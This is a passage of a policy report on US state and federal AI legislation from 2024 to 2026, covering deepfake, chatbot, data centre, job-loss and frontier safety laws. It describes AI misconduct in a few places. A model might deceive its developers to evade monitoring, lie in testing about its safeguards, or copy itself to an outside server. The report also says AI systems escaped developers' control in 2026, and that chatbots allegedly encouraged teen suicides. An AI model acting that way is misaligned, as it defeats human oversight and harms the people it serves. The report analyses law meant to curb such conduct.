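Job loss is among the most common fears about AI in the United States, but legislatures have done much more about fake intimate images, chatbots and data centres. According to Brennen, states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots or similar products, and another 28 laws on data centres. His review lists eight trends in the year's legislation, and none concerns job losses.

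The full-year total will be higher. States had passed 121 AI laws by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year, so a similar rise over the rest of 2026 would bring the total to about 145, plus about 38 data centre laws. Some of the later laws are important. For example, California enacted several bills on chatbots and on digital replicas, which are AI-made copies of a real person's face or voice, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies.

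These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. For 2025, Brennen's centre counted 159 and MultiState counted 144, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 20. The Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, included only measures likely to create direct duties for private companies. It left out updates to criminal statutes and laws on subjects such as elections and government agencies' own use of AI. Most laws in the larger counts therefore probably require little of AI companies, and 14 chatbot laws in six months is a bigger change than their share of 109 suggests.

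### Fake intimate images

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to turn photographs of her and her friends into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. The images stayed online for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat. Boys at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had done much the same to Francesca Mani, also 14. Both girls later campaigned for a federal law.

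Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, led the effort in the House. The Senate passed the bill that December, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed the bill in February by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objected, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump, whose wife had campaigned for the bill, signed it in May.

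The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to let victims request removal by sending a signed notice that identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that don't comply.

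Large platforms could accept the removal rule fairly easily because they already handled complaints about images, and Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the bill. The rule places no duty on the company whose AI model made the fake. Free speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that platforms with only 48 hours to act would delete lawful material instead of checking each request. This is a serious criticism, but it persuaded hardly anyone in Congress.

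Some governments have since passed laws aimed at the businesses behind the images. Engine describes a California law, AB 621, that makes companies liable if they keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after someone has notified them. The European Union has banned "nudification" apps.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act only partly supports the misdirection argument. It addressed a visible harm, which fits the argument, but the Senate passed it without objection, which takes very little of the chamber's time. It's hard to see which frontier safety bill it could have displaced.

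### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September.

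States passed the laws, even though the hearing was in Congress. In California, Garcia supported SB 243, a bill by the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. It requires companion chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

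The Future of Privacy Forum attributes lawmakers' interest in chatbots during 2025 to court cases and incidents like these. Legislators did not need proof that a chatbot had caused a death to pass any of the laws. Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and they agreed to settle with her in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused the death in her case.

New York had passed a similar but more limited law earlier in 2025. At that point only two states, both run by Democrats, had companion chatbot laws. According to Brennen, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed one in the first half of 2026. The parties still disagreed about details. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental supervision.

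Other counts are lower because they use narrower definitions. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states, but only ten of the laws are new, since the list includes the 2025 laws in California and New York. It puts laws that cover only mental health chatbots in a separate group, while Brennen's 14 include laws that are only similar to companion chatbot laws.

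All 12 laws on the narrower list require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. All except New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's law also add protections for children, such as blocking sexual content. Their other requirements vary. Colorado makes companies use reasonable methods to estimate a user's age. Connecticut bars companies from offering children a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions, which is closer to banning a product than to requiring a warning.

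Tennessee may have gone furthest, though accounts of its law conflict. Engine reports that a new state law, SB 1493, makes it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. That class of felony carries at least 15 years in prison in Tennessee, and Engine reports that victims can also claim $150,000 in damages. But Tobey and colleagues leave Tennessee out of their 12 states and mention it only among those with laws on mental health chatbots. Engine represents start-ups, which have an interest in making state regulation look extreme. Read literally, the provision would cover almost every chatbot on the market, so prosecutors would have to ignore nearly all violations. The same legislature passed another bill that only ordered a study of chatbot regulation.

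New York returned to the subject in October 2026 with a law that regulates how chatbots behave with children. From January 2027, companies may not offer children 12 categories of chatbot features (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it has emotions, use flattery or encourage secrecy (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), and a court could order a company to shut its chatbot down. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the categories were vague. The ban on flattery, for instance, might or might not cover a chatbot that tells a child her essay is good.

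California took a less direct route to stricter rules. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a tougher bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, because he thought it might in effect ban children from using chatbots. Common Sense Media then turned its proposal into a ballot measure for November 2026. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January the two agreed on a joint version that included independent safety audits. In September, before the election, Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, so one of the campaign's main demands became law without a popular vote.

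Many specialists want risk assessments and outside audits for the most powerful models too. California's chatbot audits will look for risks to children, and an auditor could approve a chatbot without testing whether it can help someone make a pathogen. But the state will still have to decide which auditors count as independent and what developers must show them. Legislators who have settled those questions may find it easier to require a broader audit, the kind of spillover Kingdon described.

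States could also act without passing new laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults.

### Data centres

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and a utility may have to build power lines and generating capacity to supply it. If the utility spreads the cost across all its customers, households pay more. They may also have to cover the remaining cost if the data centre closes early. Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 requires utilities to create special rates for very large customers, so that those customers cover the costs they cause even if they leave.

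For about 15 years, state laws on data centres did little except give them tax breaks. That began to change in 2025, and in 2026 both Republican-led and Democratic-led states passed restrictions. Brennen reports that Alabama created a review process for large electricity contracts, Idaho limited data centres' sources of cooling water, and Washington and Maine cut tax breaks. In July, New Jersey passed three laws to lower electricity costs, including one that sets separate rates for data centres, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from campaigners who wanted New York to follow.

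Opponents of data centres often wanted to stop construction altogether. Dozens of cities adopted moratoria, and in April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide one. Its bill, LD 307, would have halted permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, although she said in her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that she supported a moratorium. She objected that the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where the mill's closure in 2023 had cost hundreds of jobs.

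O'Connor (2026) later reported, in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, that emails showed the project's developer had sought letters of local support to give Mills "cover" for a veto. One campaign group said it had helped the public send nearly 6,880 letters to elected officials and that the moratorium had strong support in both parties. But Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes nearly unanimous support among Democrats but overall support well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The legislature let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council instead.

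New York's legislature passed its own bill in June, with a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts and new rules on their energy use. Democratic leaders acknowledged they needed to respond to voters' concerns before the November election, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. On 14 July, before the bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own pause, which her office said would address residents' concerns more quickly.

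Her order covers fewer projects because it applies only to those of 50 megawatts or more and exempts facilities such as hospitals and universities. Hochul described it as a one-year pause, but it lasts until officials finish an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). On 2 December the legislature's bill had not yet reached the governor, and its supporters argued that the pause was too weak, as Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026). New York has the country's first statewide pause, but a governor could withdraw it because it was imposed by executive order.

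Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, also vetoed data centre rules. One of his deputies later urged Congress to pass them, according to Robinson (2026) in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*. A governor may want strict rules for data centres everywhere but worry that a state acting alone would lose investment to its neighbours.

Many voters acted on data centres without their legislatures. By 13 November 2026, they had decided 47 ballot measures, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Of the 38 measures scheduled by September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). In Ohio, the cities of Piqua and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury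 banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

The score of 46 to 1 exaggerates public agreement because petitions succeed where opponents are already organised and some of the measures were only advisory. But opposition extends beyond those places. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

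These votes fit the theory that people who distrust both companies and officials prefer bans and ballot measures. They are weaker evidence of distrust of AI itself, because voters told reporters that they worried about electricity, water, noise and land. Those voters might have voted the same way on a large warehouse or an aluminium smelter.

Data centre moratoria are nevertheless among the strictest AI-related measures any American government has adopted, because they stop construction, while most chatbot laws only change how a product works. The moratoria do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because a developer can train the same model in another state. If enough states adopted them, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development, but the bills in Maine and New York were not designed to do that.

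### Why job losses produced few laws

A large majority of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. Yet most of the laws and bills that mention work are meant to regulate how employers use AI, not to preserve jobs.

Governor Newsom's vetoes in California show how hard it is to enact laws protecting workers from automation. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill, with large bipartisan majorities, that would have required a trained person aboard every heavy self-driving truck. The Teamsters union supported it to protect drivers' jobs and road safety. Newsom vetoed it, saying existing law gave regulators enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill the next year. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. AB 1883, a bill on workplace surveillance and AI in employment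 decisions, passed the California Assembly in May 2026. But requiring a human to make dismissal decisions would not stop a manager from replacing a worker with AI because it is cheaper.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 that large employers report how many jobs they had cut because of AI. Their bill would have provided evidence for a later law, though it would not have saved any jobs directly. Since March 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, a change it made without legislation. In the first year, hardly any said yes.

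Those answers could mean that AI had eliminated few jobs, or that employers did not want to admit it. An employer may often not know whether AI was responsible. A company might dismiss 50 customer service staff because sales fell, then find it doesn't need to replace them because a chatbot now handles most calls. Other people are harmed without being dismissed, such as a graduate who cannot find a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors. She could not easily tell a legislative committee which company had harmed her.

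Remedies for job losses are also expensive and divisive. A ban on replacing workers would raise costs for employers, who could move to another state, and customers who benefit from cheaper services might oppose it. Taxpayers would have to fund retraining or longer unemployment benefits. Republicans and Democrats may both fear job losses, but they have long disagreed about how much the government should interfere with hiring and firing. States do fund training programmes, but the Future of Privacy Forum leaves them out of its count because they place few duties on companies that build or use AI.

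Governments have found it easier to protect particular groups of workers. New York restricted state agencies from using AI in ways that would cut their employees' hours or duties, which it could do because the state was the employer. Several states have banned chatbots from offering therapy, and Colorado now requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends that a health insurer deny a claim. Legislators defended such rules as protection for patients, but the rules also preserve work for therapists and doctors. Professions that can present their jobs as a safeguard for the public may therefore get protection that call-centre staff do not.

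### What the successful bills had in common

The successful bills had identifiable victims, clear culprits, affordable remedies and support in both parties. Job losses lack most of these advantages.

| Fear | Who was harmed | Who was to blame | Cost of the usual remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | Named teenagers | The person who posted the image and the platform that left it up | Low for platforms | 409–2 in the House |
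| Companion chatbots | Named teenagers | A few well-known companies | Low for warnings, higher for design rules and audits | Laws in Republican-run and Democratic-run states |
| Data centres | Neighbours and electricity customers | The developer of a particular site | Low for most voters, high for developers | Restrictions in states run by both parties |
| Job losses | Often impossible to say | Employers, AI developers and competitors | High for employers or taxpayers | Shared worry but little agreement on a remedy |

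In December 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and data centres. Brennen thinks the exceptions may have encouraged states to legislate on both, though he expects these subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

When governors decide whether to sign a bill, they seem to give the most weight to what people would lose under it. Supporters of the LEAD for Kids Act could point to the same victims and companies as supporters of SB 243, but Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would deprive children of a useful product. In Maine, Mills agreed with the purpose of the moratorium but vetoed it because one town would lose a project it wanted. Both cases suggest that a sympathetic victim can get a bill passed but may not prevent a veto if someone else would lose something valuable.

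The four advantages may better explain why legislators choose a subject than which bills become law. State legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in the first half of 2026, and supporters of nearly all of them could cite the same tragedies, but about six in seven had not become law by July.

The scarcity of laws on jobs counts against the simplest version of the misdirection argument. If lawmakers just followed public fear, they would have passed many laws about unemployment. They seem to act on fears they can remedy cheaply. This should worry advocates of frontier safety laws less than it might seem, because requiring a developer only to write and publish a safety plan is also cheap, though a plan alone may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

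## State laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws that require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. Legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

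### SB 1047 and its amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to develop and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, which wants to limit the power of large companies; and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Most of the registered opponents were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce.

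The first version of the bill required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). A developer that could rule this out avoided most of the bill's other duties, but had to certify its decision under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

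The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer would need to train a model to test it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption in June, but this made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to assess its risks. The committee also amended the bill to require outside audits and ban the release of dangerous models. The earlier wording required developers to "refrain" from releasing them, which arguably meant they only had to try.

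Wiener then weakened the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of one of the sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". A company that ran every sensible test and still missed a danger might fail the first standard but pass the second. The amendments made the bill stricter in one respect, by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of only sending them to the state.

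The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was written for models that nobody had yet built.

A developer would have had to do the following:

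- Before training, secure the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that an outsider could check.
- Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one.
- Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
- After release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

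The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power to identify any customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the computers that customer was using.

Penalties would have risen with the size of the model. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm and up to $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sued for damages or asked a court to order a developer to stop.

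### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by roughly three votes to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the bill's premise, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security, and a large model would face strict rules even when people used it for the most basic tasks. He also wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

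The point about small models is fair, since a small model trained on virology data could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. But this is a reason to cover more models, and a year later Newsom signed a law that used the same computing threshold and put its main duties only on companies with high revenue. The objection about size therefore can't explain why he rejected one bill and signed the other. The bills differed much more in what they required developers to do.

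Newsom also noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days, and he listed deepfakes, privacy and workforce disruption among the current risks that legislators had addressed. This gives the misdirection argument some support, because a governor who has just signed laws against visible harms can reject a frontier AI bill without looking idle. It does not show that those laws kept the legislature from acting on SB 1047, which it also passed.

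### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a replacement. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. In their final report, published in June 2025, they asked policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. They wanted companies to disclose more about their models and report incidents. They cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about lung cancer, as a warning about leaving disclosure to companies.

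Newsom had asked for evidence and had chosen the experts in the group. They did not endorse any bill, but they wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their draft in March, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a narrower bill. After the report came out, his office changed the bill to match it more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Legislators then scaled it back further to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records that they dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million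 to $500 million.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the signing announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic had supported the bill and that Meta called it a positive step. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to that bill in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

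SB 53 kept the computing threshold, the written safety plan, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the checks on people who rent computing power. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and responds to incidents. The law sets no standard for how good the framework must be, but the company must follow it and must not make misleading statements about it.

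SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did, and counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 listed a model's escape as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 might not require a report if, for example, a model copied itself to an outside server and its developer deleted the copy before anyone was hurt.

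SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against helping to build a bioweapon are working. This requirement is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than anything in the chatbot or deepfake laws. It does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it, which excludes many of the experiments in which researchers have observed such behaviour.

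The law also covers models before their release. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of a model. These summaries are confidential, so voters who distrust AI companies have to rely on state officials to read them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Democrats Andrew Gounardes in the Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly sponsored it. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for their models, and banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million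 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, attributes the changes to a conflict between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

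Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. They replaced the threshold based on training costs with one of $500 million in revenue, lowered the fines, and removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

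New York kept some rules that are tougher than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the large ones must help fund it. The department can also write its own rules, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators update the definitions of the developers and models that SB 53 covers. If New York's officials use their power well, the RAISE Act could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature. Much depends on whether the office can hire people who understand frontier models. It won't start enforcing the law until January 2027.

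### Illinois and the return of outside audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The act copies most of its definitions and duties from California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also prevents cities and counties from regulating AI.

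The Illinois act's main addition is that it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

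Supporters and opponents both saw weaknesses in the audits. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that TechNet, a trade association, objected to private auditors making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. He wanted outside experts to assess the models' risks and help decide when the models were ready for release.

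Wisor's criticism is the more serious for anyone worried about catastrophe, but such audits could still be useful. A developer under pressure to launch before a competitor may be tempted to skip a test it promised to run, and an auditor with access to its records could find out.

OpenAI supported SB 315, although it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that federal leadership was still the better option, but she thought Illinois, California and New York could set "a de facto national direction of travel" if their laws were aligned. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

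This reason is plausible because a company that already complies with the rules in California and New York loses little when a third state copies them, and it gains some protection against a fourth state writing different ones. SB 315 is also much milder than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general go to court over a model that OpenAI wanted to release, whereas under SB 315 an auditor will check whether OpenAI has done what it said it would do. But OpenAI did accept annual audits, which opponents had managed to get removed from SB 53. Its endorsement therefore reflects a change in what legislators asked for and probably some change in what OpenAI would accept.

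### Connecticut's narrower law

Accounts differ over whether Connecticut's SB 5, also enacted in the first half of 2026, belongs with these laws. Brennen's review attributes only the whistleblower protections to it. Levi and colleagues also seem to leave Connecticut out, since they call Illinois the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting obligations on large AI developers.

On this reading, an engineer at a frontier developer has some protection if she reports a catastrophic risk, but Connecticut does not require her employer to publish a safety framework or report the incident. The protection is most useful alongside the other states' laws, because a whistleblower who can show that a company broke its published framework has a much stronger case than one who can only say that its models seem dangerous.

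### The duties compared

The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws. The columns for New York and Illinois describe large developers' duties once each law is fully in force.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any that train a model with over 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million | Any that train a model with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Closely follows SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
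| Catastrophic risk | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes by an AI system | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model that evades control | Closely follows SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Main duties | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, testing, yearly audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, help pay for oversight | Publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, yearly audit from 2028 |
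| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws set the threshold for catastrophe far below the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used. An attack that killed 60 people would count. The laws therefore cover disasters that a society could recover from as well as those it could not.

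A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. SB 1047 would have allowed fines at least ten times as large for a first violation that caused harm, because the cheapest model it covered cost $100 million to train. Under the laws that passed, bad publicity will probably worry a developer more than the fine.

### Expert warnings and public worry in the sponsors' case

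In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 relied mainly on experts. The June committee analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It then quotes the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and a statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In the bill's findings, legislators warned of weapons of mass destruction and did not mention public opinion.

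Wiener made a simpler argument to reporters: "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen." Voters who remembered what had happened with social media could follow it. After the veto, Economic Security California Action appealed directly to public opinion in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), although polls commissioned by supporters and opponents had produced conflicting results.

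Supporters of SB 53 used both endorsements and parents' experience with social media to argue for the bill. Wiener's office published endorsements from researchers and company founders. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom that children would be safer if social media had started out with similar rules, although nobody had yet seen the harms that SB 53 addressed.

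At the 2026 signing of SB 315 in Illinois, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Pritzker spoke about distrust of companies and politicians, warning against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability and accusing many in Washington of being captive to special interests.

The appeals therefore seem to have shifted from expert forecasts to recent harms and distrust of companies, as the political-support argument predicts. But the evidence is uneven, because staff write committee analyses for legislators, while governors speak to voters at signing ceremonies. Experts also kept their influence over the laws' contents. Newsom's working group shaped SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied much of that law.

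The timing of the laws also suggests that regulating visible harms does not prevent legislatures from addressing catastrophic ones. California enacted SB 53 and its first companion chatbot law within weeks of each other, and New York passed both kinds of law in 2025. But chatbot regulation does not reliably lead to frontier safety laws, since most of the states that regulated companion chatbots in 2026 did not enact one.

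## Congress, the White House and the AI incidents of 2026

Congress had enacted no frontier safety law by early December 2026, but its members were proposing much stricter rules than they had a year earlier. In mid-2025, Republican leaders tried to block state AI regulation for up to ten years. AI systems later escaped their developers' control, and voters heard about it. By the end of 2026, members of both parties had drafted bills that would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model, and the newest of these would leave stronger state laws in place.

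### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a milder version with him but rejected it because she feared it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

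Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Blackburn mainly wanted to save laws on visible harms, not laws on catastrophic risk, but the ban would have blocked both. California enacted SB 53 three months later. Worry about children had helped to protect a law that many risk specialists wanted, which is the opposite of what the misdirection argument predicts.

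Congress also left a block on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. President Trump had wanted one, but Republican leaders removed it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order also directed officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, except those on child safety and data centres.

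These exceptions did favour visible-harm laws, because a state legislator could regulate children's chatbots with little fear of a federal lawsuit, while the sponsor of a frontier safety bill had no such assurance. But this advantage came from the president's policy, not from a shortage of legislators' time. Tennessee gutted its frontier bill under White House pressure, while Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, dismissed the threat. By June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state or withhold money.

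### A change of course in the spring

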